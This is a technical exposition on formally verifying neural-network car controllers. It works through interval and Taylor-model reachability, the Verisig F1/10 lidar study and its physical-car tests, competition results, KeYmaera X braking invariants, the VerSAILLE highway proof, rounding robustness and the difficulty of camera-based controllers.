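ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose z lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Then z + 1 lies in [0.75, 1.25], so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU gives a value in [0, 0.25]. The difference between the two seems to be at least 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and at most 1.25 − 0 = 1.25, so the interval bound is [0.5, 1.25].

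The true range is [0.75, 1], a third as wide as the interval bound. When z is negative, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is z + 1, which lies between 0.75 and 1. When z is positive, the output is (z + 1) − z, which is always 1. An output of 1.25 would require z to be 0.25 in the first neuron and 0 or less in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two neurons' inputs as independent, although both receive the same z.

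Splitting the input range into four pieces of width 0.125 tightens the bounds, and the interval bounds on the pieces combine to [0.75, 1.125]. Keeping z in the formula for as long as possible gives the same result without splitting. Over the whole range, ReLU(z) lies between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.125, so the output, z + 1 − ReLU(z), lies between 0.5z + 0.875 and 0.5z + 1. Putting the smallest z into the lower bound and the largest into the upper bound gives [0.75, 1.125].

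| Method | Bounds on the output | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.5, 1.25] | 0.75 |
| Intervals, four pieces | [0.75, 1.125] | 0.375 |
| Straight-line bounds | [0.75, 1.125] | 0.375 |
| Straight-line bounds, split at z = 0 | [0.75, 1] | 0.25 |
| True range | [0.75, 1] | 0.25 |

Straight-line bounds with a single split are exact here because each ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero. Many tools combine these bounds with splitting, and split where a neuron could switch between zero and a positive output.

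### How the slack grows around the loop

Reachability analysis starts each round from the result of the previous one, so a loose bound on one command, which might do little harm by itself, carries over into later rounds. Suppose a car's sideways error e starts within 20 cm of zero, and at every step the controller applies a correction u = −0.5e, so that the new error, e + u, is half the old one.

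Interval arithmetic puts the error e in [−0.2, 0.2] and the correction u in [−0.1, 0.1], so it puts the new error in [−0.3, 0.3]. The true error is now at most 10 cm, but the computed bound has grown to 30 cm. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the correction as independent of the error, so it includes the case where a car that is 20 cm too far left steers further left. The bound grows by half at every step. After ten steps, it is about 11.5 m, while the true error is at most 0.2 mm.

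Splitting the starting range only delays this problem. If the engineer divides the range into 40 pieces, each 1 cm wide, the width of each computed piece still grows by half at every step and reaches 58 cm after ten steps. Forty times as much computation therefore gains about nine steps. Splitting also takes much more computation when the state has several dimensions. With ten pieces per dimension, there are 100 cases in two dimensions and a million in six.

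### Taylor models

The calculation gives a much tighter bound if it tracks how the correction depends on the error. Substituting u = −0.5e gives e + u = 0.5e, so the bound halves at every step, as the true error does.

A Taylor model applies this idea to more complicated functions. It represents each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error. For example, many networks replace ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. When z is between −0.25 and 0.25, tanh z differs from z − z³/3 by less than 0.00014, so a program can replace tanh with that polynomial and carry the error interval along. It can treat the sines and cosines in the car's equations the same way, and add time as another variable to cover the motion between commands.

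The error interval still needs care because it can grow like any ordinary interval. If it started at 0.00013 and grew by 50% at each step, it would exceed 0.1 after 17 of the 70 steps needed for a 7 s proof.

Tools often use one kind of set for the plant and another for the neural network. Schilling and colleagues, in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. A zonotope is a symmetrical shape, such as a parallelogram, that a program can pass through a network's layers with little computation. Converting between the two kinds of set in every control cycle loses information about which quantities depend on each other, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. The group developed a conversion that keeps more of the dependencies. With it, they became the first to analyse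 every problem in a yearly competition for neural network control systems.

### Verisig and the F1/10 car

The F1/10 study of 2020 tested how far such methods could go with a network that steers from lidar readings. It used Verisig, a tool that Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, built around a convenient property of smooth neurons. Define g(t) = tanh(tx) for a neuron with input x. Then g starts at 0 and obeys

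dg/dt = x(1 − g²)

At t = 1, it equals tanh x, which is the neuron's output. A program that can follow a car's equations of motion through time can therefore compute a neuron's output by following this equation for one unit of artificial time. Verisig does this layer by layer, then follows the car's equations until the next command. The result is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches between sets of equations. An existing program, Flow*, then computes the system's reachable sets with Taylor models. Verisig cannot handle ReLU because ReLU's output has a sharp bend at zero.

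In the study, the car drove along a corridor with right-angled turns at constant throttle, and the network chose only the steering angle. The car started anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor. In 7 s, it had time to reach top speed, take a right turn and get roughly halfway along the next corridor. Ivanov and colleagues combined the kinematic bicycle model with a model of the lidar, and tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls.

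The lidar model was harder to handle. Near a turn, a laser ray can hit any of four walls, and the formula for the measured distance depends on which one it hits. If the computed set of positions is large enough that a ray could hit either of two walls, Verisig has to follow each possibility as a separate path. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall add to the difficulty because the distances they measure are very sensitive to the car's heading. The group could not express this sensor model in any of the other tools then available.

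They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for each step without a crash and a penalty of 100 for crashing. They also added a penalty proportional to the square of the steering angle to encourage smooth steering, which would be easier to verify. The training algorithms were DDPG and the later TD3, which uses an extra network to make training more stable. Each controller had two hidden layers between its input and output.

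A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but these networks received 21, 41 or 61. The group split the 20 cm starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide. If the proof failed, they tried again with smaller pieces, down to 0.1 cm. They gave up on a proof if it still had not succeeded after 10 hours on the smallest pieces.

| Training | Neurons per hidden layer | Lidar rays | Result | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
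| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 controllers verified | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | not finished |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3, software crash on the third | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 98 of 100 pieces of one controller | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | not finished |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | not finished |

These times are for a single piece. Even the fastest proof, with 40 pieces at just over an hour each, took about 42 hours of computing, although an 80-core machine could process many pieces at once. The group concluded that Verisig could handle about 40 rays, which is less than 4% of a full scan. Strictly speaking, the proof for 41 rays is incomplete because two of the 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours, so the proof doesn't apply to a car that starts in the 4 mm those two pieces cover.

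Bounding the network's output took only about 10% of the computing time, ranging from 5% to 12% in the successful runs. Most of the rest went on the lidar model, and the remainder on the car's motion. A faster method for bounding the network could therefore have shortened the proofs by only about a tenth.

A larger network did not always take longer to verify. One controller with 128 neurons per layer was the quickest of all, partly because it led to fewer separate paths than the smaller TD3 networks. The controllers that needed smaller pieces were very sensitive to their inputs, and in simulation they drove quite differently when their starting positions changed slightly.

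### The same controllers on a physical car

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve 21-ray controllers on a physical car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. When a ray bounced off a reflective surface, the lidar often registered no obstacle in that direction. They therefore ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is less demanding than the 0.3 m margin in the proof. The totals below add up the published results for individual controllers.

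| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| The 7 that passed verification | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| The 5 that did not | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| The 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

Two verified controllers were safe in only 0 and 2 of their ten uncovered runs. The proofs were still valid for the model, but in the model a lidar ray always measured the distance to the wall it hit, so reflections gave the networks readings that the model could not produce. Verified controllers also crashed in six of their 70 covered runs, and the group attributed the crashes in covered runs to lidar faults that it could not eliminate.

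When the corridor resembled the model, about 90% of the covered runs were safe, so the model described that corridor fairly well. But verified controllers were safe in 91% of these runs and unverified controllers in 90%, so passing verification did not help predict which controllers would be safer. The group's conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this corridor is therefore stronger than their results support.

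How easily a controller passed was more informative. The five that passed with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 2 of 20. The training algorithm could also explain the difference, because all five in the first group were trained with TD3 and both in the second with DDPG. With only ten runs per controller, even ten safe runs are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

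The group reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. One DDPG controller, which had crashed in all ten uncovered runs, was safe in 24% of simulated runs. A TD3 controller that had been safe in nine of the ten uncovered runs was safe in 75% of simulated runs. Even with the fault pattern known, neither training algorithm could produce a controller that coped with it.

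### Faster tools and proofs for one turn at a time

Later work first tried to reduce the computing time. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* replaces each neuron's activation function with a Taylor series and a worst-case error bound, so the tool no longer has to follow a differential equation for every neuron.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues went further in *Verisig 2.0* by dealing with the growing error intervals. The intervals grow partly because, in several dimensions, they form a box whose sides line up with the axes. Suppose the equations rotate a square set by 10° at each step. The square keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around it has sides 16% longer. If the program replaces the square with that box at every step, the sides are nearly four times their correct length after a 90° turn.

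Preconditioning reduces this growth by changing the coordinates so that the box turns with the set. Shrink wrapping absorbs the error interval into the polynomial, which becomes slightly larger, so the program can track the error's dependencies. Verisig 2.0 also spreads the work over many processors. On ten test problems, *Verisig 2.0* reports greater accuracy than three other tools and speed-ups of up to 21 times over one and 268 times over another. *POLAR-Express* (2023) later reported the tightest sets and the best efficiency in a comparison with six other tools. Each tool's developers ran their own comparison, so the yearly competitions are a better guide to the state of the art.

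A faster tool still has to analyze the car's whole run, and a lap has many corners. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues) therefore divides the track into segments, each with its own mode, such as going straight or turning.

The separate proofs join up only if every state in which the car can leave one segment is among the starting states of the next proof. Suppose a proof for a right turn covers every car that enters within 10 cm of the middle and within 2° of straight ahead, and shows that it leaves within 8 cm and 1.5°. If an identical turn follows, the same proof applies again. The engineer therefore needs one proof for each kind of segment, however many segments the track contains. But each proof has to cover every way the car might enter, which can be a larger set of states than a single starting line. The program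 also has to recognise which segment the car is in, and if it misidentifies the segment, the proof no longer applies.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

The ARCH competition compares tools for verifying neural networks in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems, all on the same hardware. The table gives results for three of the tools on some of these problems. A time means the tool proved the property.

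| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car model reaching a target, 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| The same robot, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
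| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit, 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The cruise control problem is the closest to ordinary driving. The network's car starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind another car, and must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 s while the leader slows down. All four tools proved this in a few seconds or less. But the leader brakes at only about 2 m/s², a tenth of the race-car braking in the earlier following-distance example, and the network receives the exact distance and speeds.

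The robot problem compares ordinary and robust training on the same network design. Robust training adjusts the network using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 2.3 s to verify the robustly trained controller and 412 s to verify the ordinary one, and JuliaReach completed the proof only for the robustly trained one. Engineers who intend to verify a controller can therefore save a lot of work by planning for verification during training.

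None of the controllers in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. None receives lidar readings, so the results give no direct evidence of progress on the part of the F1/10 problem that took the most time. The 12 problems were the same as in 2025, and each tool solved almost the same ones as it had then. The tools mainly improved in speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

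Frequent commands make a proof particularly difficult. In one problem, a cart has to balance a pole for 10 s with 50 commands a second, which takes 500 rounds of the procedure. CORA completed the proof only after reducing the starting range to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions. TII EuroRacing's full-size car receives 100 commands a second, so a 7 s proof for it would need 700 rounds, ten times as many as the F1/10 proof.

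Small differences in the model can also change whether a controller is found safe. A real digital controller holds each command fixed until the next one arrives, but the fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously. On a single-pendulum problem, immrax found a violation in this continuous model, while the other three tools proved that the controller was safe when it updated at fixed intervals. Both results are correct for their models, but an engineer would install the controller that updates at fixed intervals.

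### Why a network alone is easier to verify

A separate competition, VNN-COMP, tests tools on networks without a plant. A typical problem is to prove that a network will still classify an image correctly if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. The competition had 24 main benchmarks in 2026, up from 16 in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

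CROWN-Reach builds on the winning tool, but it took almost an hour on the quadrotor, whose network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. The difficulty comes from the control loop in which the network runs.

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either off, with an output of zero, or on, so there is a finite number of on/off patterns to check. For any one pattern, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly find its highest and lowest outputs. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but good tools can rule out most of them in large groups. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, although checking every pattern would eventually give an answer.

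Even that assurance is lost once the car is included, because its equations contain sines, cosines and products of changing quantities, so the whole system is no longer a collection of linear pieces. Ivanov and colleagues point out that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no program can settle every case, however long it runs. Tools therefore work with over-approximations. They also have to repeat the analysis over many steps of the control loop, whereas verifying the network alone takes one pass from an input set that the engineer has specified exactly.

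A proof about the network alone can establish a limit on how far lidar errors can change the steering angle, but neither that limit nor a small Lipschitz constant shows that the car will miss the wall.

Verification tools can still fail to reach an answer when they check only the network. The competition includes image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 s per property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 (5%) of 60,000 properties of these networks. For one network, it ran out of time on 14%.

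The tools can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for an unknown result or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but claimed proofs are harder to check. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after searching sampled inputs for the worst case. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a sound proof. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

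### What "not verified" means

A controller may fail verification because it is unsafe, because the bounds are too loose or because the program runs out of time. The small network from the start of this section shows the difference between the first two. The property that its output never exceeds 0.9 is false, because an input of z = 0 gives an output of 1. If the limit is 1.1 instead, the property is true, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it because it gives an upper bound of 1.25.

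To show that a controller is unsafe, a tool needs an actual run that violates the safety property. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis to rule out numerical errors in the simulator as the cause. In one of the double pendulum problems, three tools found that the controller leaves the permitted range. Sasaki and colleagues give the starting point that CROWN-Reach used, so anyone can repeat the run.

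When simulations look safe but the computed set keeps growing, loose bounds are the likely cause. This happened when CORA was used on the spacecraft docking problem. The quadrotor is an even clearer case, because JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a property that CORA and CROWN-Reach proved. An engineer can try smaller pieces, a tighter method or another tool. If the computed set still reaches the wall from one piece, however small, that piece is a good place to search for a real crash.

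A verification attempt that runs out of time gives little evidence about whether the controller is safe. One DDPG controller that Verisig could not verify was safe in all ten covered runs and eight of the ten uncovered ones. Verisig or Flow* crashed on another controller, which was safe in nine of ten runs in each condition.

Tools can often complete a proof if the engineer reduces the starting set, but the smaller proof may be much less useful. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe with the starting range narrowed from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of six dimensions, which left a trillionth of the original volume. By contrast, the incomplete F1/10 proof with 41 rays covers 98% of the starting range. A team could use it by positioning the car at the start to within a few millimetres, away from the two unproved pieces.

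## Proofs with no time limit

The F1/10 proof covers only 7 s of driving, so it would still be correct if the car hit a wall after 7.1 s. Analysing a longer run would extend this limit but not remove it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control system can't depend on how long the trip is.

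One way around this is to reuse the proof for a single turn, which covers any number of identical turns if the car always leaves the turn in a state that the proof accepts as a starting state. The reused proof has no time limit, but this method often fails because loose bounds make the computed set of exit states too large. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automated drug-delivery system, therefore goes slightly too far in describing tools such as Verisig 2.0 as fundamentally limited to finite periods because their approximation errors add up. For some problems, an engineer can avoid computing sets by writing the invariant as a formula and proving it with algebra.

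### The braking invariant

An invariant proves safety if it holds at the start, every action the controller may take preserves it until the next action, and every state that satisfies it is safe. It then holds after the first control interval, therefore after the second, and so on for as long as the car drives.

The safety property itself is rarely an invariant. A car 1 m from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The invariant has to exclude states where a crash is unavoidable, as well as the crash itself.

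Let d be the distance to a fixed obstacle, v the car's speed and b the deceleration that the brakes are guaranteed to deliver. The car needs v²/(2b) to stop, which suggests the invariant

v² ≤ 2bd

While the car brakes, v falls at a rate of b and d falls at a rate of v. The difference 2bd − v² therefore changes at a rate of

2b(−v) − 2v(−b) = 0

Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s². The difference 2bd − v² is 480 − 400 = 80. It is still 80 when the car stops, so 2 × 8 × d = 80 and the car is 5 m from the obstacle. If the brakes are stronger than b, the difference grows and the car stops sooner.

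Braking is always permitted, but a car that only brakes is useless. Suppose the controller acts at least once every T seconds and wants to accelerate at a rate of a until its next turn. After T seconds, the speed is v + aT and the car has covered vT + ½aT². The invariant must still hold at that point:

(v + aT)² ≤ 2b(d − vT − ½aT²)

Rearranging gives the distance the car needs before it may accelerate:

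d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(vT + ½aT²)

The first term is the braking distance at the current speed. The second allows for the distance covered during the interval and the extra braking distance caused by the higher speed. Checking the end of the interval is enough, because 2bd − v² shrinks at a rate of 2v(a + b) while the car accelerates, so it is smallest at the end.

The table gives the distance needed at 20 m/s with b = 8 m/s².

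| Next command | T = 0.1 s | T = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Keep the same speed | 27.0 m | 45.0 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 27.8 m | 54.6 m |

With the faster controller, a car 26 m from the obstacle must brake immediately, but one 28 m away may still accelerate for a tenth of a second. Control barrier functions, which some safety filters use while a car drives, rely on the same idea.

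### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

Differential dynamic logic (dL) can express the whole argument as one formula:

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The star means that the controller and the car can take turns any number of times, so the claim has no time limit. The two parts inside the brackets are

control: a := −b ∪ (a := *; ?(0 ≤ a ≤ A ∧ C))
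motion: t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

The symbol := sets a value, := * assigns any value, and ∪ marks a choice. A question mark lets the run continue only if the condition after it holds. C is the distance condition for accelerating, A is the highest acceleration, and a prime marks a rate of change. The motion lasts at most T seconds before the controller acts again.

The control line describes a family of controllers, which researchers call a control envelope. The envelope includes any controller that always either brakes fully or chooses an acceleration satisfying C, and one proof covers all of them.

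KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for dL. A person supplies the invariant and guides the proof, and the program checks every step. It can use a calculation of rates of change like the one above instead of solving the equations of motion, so it also works for equations whose solutions nobody can write down. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues note in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* that the soundness of KeYmaera X depends on a core of about 2,000 lines of code, which has its own formal proof of correctness. KeYmaera X leaves the final inequalities to an outside algebra program such as Mathematica, so the user has to trust that program too.

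### From a proved rule to a test for a network

A method called ModelPlex helps connect the proof, which covers an envelope, to the particular neural network that the car runs. It turns the control part of a proved dL model into an ordinary formula about the values before and after the controller acts. In the obstacle example, the formula is true if the new acceleration is −b, or if it lies between 0 and A and satisfies C. A program can evaluate such a formula almost instantly while the car drives.

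VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues developed, uses the same formula before the car drives. If the network computes the acceleration f(d, v), a network verifier has to prove that for every d and v

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd → f(d, v) is an acceleration that the formula permits

This condition contains no equations of motion and no time steps. The KeYmaera X proof already covers the motion, so the verifier analyses the network only once and errors don't build up around the control loop. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds for the network with no time limit. The check covers only states inside the invariant, because outside it a crash may be unavoidable whatever the network does.

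The condition contains squares and products, but off-the-shelf network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The group therefore built a tool, now called NCubeV, that approximates the condition with linear pieces, passes these to an existing verifier, and checks any suspected violations exactly. It can also list every region of inputs where the network violates the condition. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it proved safety with no time limit in some scenarios and listed the unsafe regions in others.

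### The 2025 highway proof

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these methods to a neural network driving a car on a highway. The model has two cars in one lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as its limits allow. Neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed.

Let x_e and v_e be the position and speed of the network's car, x_o and v_o those of a car ahead, and L the length of a car. The network's car can always brake at b_min or more, and the car ahead brakes at b_max or less. The proof starts from the condition

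x_e + v_e²/(2b_min) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2b_max)

The left side is the point where the network's car would stop, plus a car length. The right side is the point where the car ahead would stop if it braked as hard as possible. This is the obstacle rule with that second stopping point as the obstacle, and it closely resembles the RSS gap. The network's car may accelerate only if the inequality still holds with (a/b_min + 1)(v_e T + ½aT²) added to the left side.

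The proof allows the controller to act at irregular intervals, up to a maximum reaction time T, and the braking force to vary between b_min and b_max during a trip. The rule always assumes the longest interval and the weakest braking. The limits are symbols instead of numbers, so a car with different brakes needs no new proof. KeYmaera X checks the eight parts of the proof in about three minutes of computing time.

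A second theorem covers a car approaching from behind, where the network's car escapes by accelerating. But each theorem covers only one neighbouring car, so neither applies when there are cars both ahead and behind. In that case, one rule might require braking while the other requires acceleration.

Prebet and colleagues first extended the model to connect the envelope to a network. Their network outputs three scores, and the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates depending on which score is highest. They proved that this extended controller cannot do anything the original envelope forbids, used ModelPlex to derive the formula, and gave the resulting condition to NCubeV.

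### What the check found in the simulator

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. In slides about the study, Prebet and colleagues report that it didn't crash in 1,000 ordinary simulated runs. But NCubeV found 14,917 regions where the network broke the rule. Starting the simulator from states in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have avoided all of them. The 1,000 crash-free runs are evidence of a low crash rate only for the kinds of starting states and traffic in the test.

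The group traced the failures largely to the training simulator, highway-env. The other cars in it follow a model designed to study traffic congestion and almost never brake hard. The simulator also always gave the network's car its full braking force, although the specification allowed less. With only its minimum braking force, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the car in front made an emergency stop.

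The group then trained a smaller network in traffic where a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each control step. It also fixed the braking force at a single value.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions that break the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
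| Crashes found from those regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, emergency stops ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crash counts show that the second network isn't safe, despite its clean test. It isn't necessarily worse than the first, because its check covered up to five cars instead of two. Neither network passed its check, so the highway study proves that a rule is safe, but not that either network is. When a run-time program based on the rule overrode the first network's forbidden actions, crashes in the emergency-stop test fell from 996 to 0.

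Some of the differences between the model and the simulator were plain errors. In the simulator's original settings, the "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s on a "brake" command. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before they trained their own networks.

Another difference was that 221 of the second network's crashes would have happened even if the car had braked fully, which the theorem rules out. These crashes came from the simulator's use of Euler's method, which moves the cars in small time steps, and they disappeared when the steps were shorter. If each step uses the speed at its start, a car braking to a stop from speed v travels vh/2 too far, where h is the length of a step in seconds. From 30 m/s with ten steps a second, that is 1.5 m. The car in front also travels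 too far, but by less if it is slower, so the gap closes more than it should.

The group sided with its model because a written specification supported it. Without a specification, an engineer who finds such a disagreement has to measure the real car to learn whether the model or the simulator is wrong.

### What rounding can break

The proofs use exact real numbers, but a car's computer rounds. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that even a tiny error can break a proved rule. In its simplest example, a robot at distance p from a wall can only drive towards the wall or stand still. At each step of up to T seconds, it chooses a speed v for which Tv ≤ p. With exact numbers, it can reach the wall but never drive into it. Once it touches the wall, though, the only permitted speed is exactly zero, and if rounding turns that into 0.000001 m/s, the robot drives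 into the wall. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem. Stopping earlier doesn't, because later errors can gradually use up any margin.

An earlier cruise control envelope had a similar weakness, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its full rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved it again. In the obstacle example, a car 25 m away at 20 m/s can just stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but it needs 25.3 m at 7.9 m/s². An engineer could allow for this by calculating with a value of b slightly below what the brakes deliver, as the highway proof does with b_min.

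The group finds such weaknesses by treating control as a game. One player, Demon, chooses a command, and the other, Angel, changes it by up to a fixed amount δ. An envelope is robust if Demon always has a permitted command that keeps the car safe whatever Angel does. The network check must then succeed for every error up to δ, and another tool generates code whose rounding errors stay below δ.

A cruise control network with 256 neurons and over 12,000 parameters passed this check with errors of up to 1.0 in its commanded acceleration. Allowing for errors lengthened the check from about 2 minutes to 9. A second network, which chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating, passed with δ = 0.01. When two of its scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can turn "brake" into "accelerate", so both choices have to be safe wherever this can happen.

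Unlike the highway networks, these networks have guarantees with no time limit. But the cruise control model in the 2024 paper assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so its guarantee doesn't cover an emergency stop. Rounding is probably the smallest of a car's errors. For the robot, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic caused an error of at most 0.000005 m/s, while real brakes and sensors can be off by several per cent. The method handles those larger errors in the same way, and is more valuable for them.

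### The cost of finding and obeying the rule

Proving the obstacle rule takes a few lines of algebra, but proofs about a vehicle that steers are much harder. Kopylov and colleagues proved that an off-road vehicle can reach a point with the right heading and speed while staying inside a safe region. The proof took several person-months, and they believed it was the largest safety proof completed in KeYmaera X. Their first formulas, which used the vehicle's position and velocity, took hours to simplify even slightly. The proof became manageable only when they described the vehicle by the centres of its tightest left and right turns.

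Their first rule was also too cautious and rejected too many of the points that the vehicle's planner chose, so they relaxed it and proved the new version. A trained network's estimate of which points were reachable suggested that the safe region could be larger still, but they hadn't been able to prove it.

Cautious assumptions about grip make a race car much slower. On a straight, a car travelling at 70 m/s with a braking deceleration of b = 20 m/s² needs 122.5 m to stop. If the proof has to assume that only half the grip is available, b falls to 10 m/s², and the rule limits the car to 49.5 m/s with the same 122.5 m of clear track.

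Corners add to the problem because cornering and braking share the tyres' grip. Suppose the total acceleration can't exceed G = 20 m/s² in a bend of radius R = 300 m. At 70 m/s, cornering takes 16.3 m/s² and leaves only 11.5 m/s² for braking. A rule that uses this value throughout the stop requires about 212 m. But the car corners less hard as it slows, which frees more grip for braking. Allowing for this gives a sharper rule, with d measured along the bend:

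d ≥ (R/2) arcsin(v²/(GR))

The sharper rule requires only about 143 m at 70 m/s. With that distance, the simpler rule would limit the car to about 57 m/s. But the sharper rule contains an arcsine, and the arithmetic behind KeYmaera X can't handle such functions directly. The user has to replace them with extra differential equations, which makes the proof longer. Both rules treat the car as a single point and ignore tyre slip.

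None of the proofs described here covers a full-size race car at the limit of grip, and there may be no published proof that does. The highway model has no steering. Kopylov and colleagues modelled a point that steers instantly on flat ground, without tyres. Their safety net, a run-time check derived from the proof, worked in a simple simulation but couldn't yet be used on the real vehicle, which responded less quickly and accurately than the simulated one. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives a proof for a simplified model of the conventional path-following software in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The model treats the car as a kinematic bicycle, which has no tyre forces. The proof is linked to the real software by monitoring simulated drives, in which the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target.

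Kopylov and colleagues doubted that people could extend such proofs by hand to vehicles with several wheels, friction and delayed controls. Some newer work therefore automates parts of the job. *CESAR* (2023) fills in the missing conditions in an engineer's sketch of a control envelope, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose control strategies. A wrong suggestion does little harm if KeYmaera X checks the finished proof, but it can't detect that the vehicle model left out the tyres.

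## Verifying controllers that steer from camera images

Every proof so far has included a description of the controller's inputs, such as exact distances and speeds or, for the F1/10 car, lidar readings that a formula predicts from the car's position. A proof about a controller that steers from camera images needs a similar description, but nobody has an equation that predicts the brightness of every pixel from the car's position.

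### Why images are harder than laser distances

Geometry predicts where an object appears in an image. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a cone 1 m to the side appears 10 pixels from the centre when it is 10 m ahead, and 20 pixels when it is 5 m ahead. But the formula doesn't give the cone's brightness, which depends on the sun, shadows, dirt on the lens and many other things that the car's state doesn't include.

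Geometry can be enough to verify a controller in very orderly scenes. The method in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) requires that the scene divide into separate objects and that the state and motion model be known during verification. It therefore suits simulators better than real roads.

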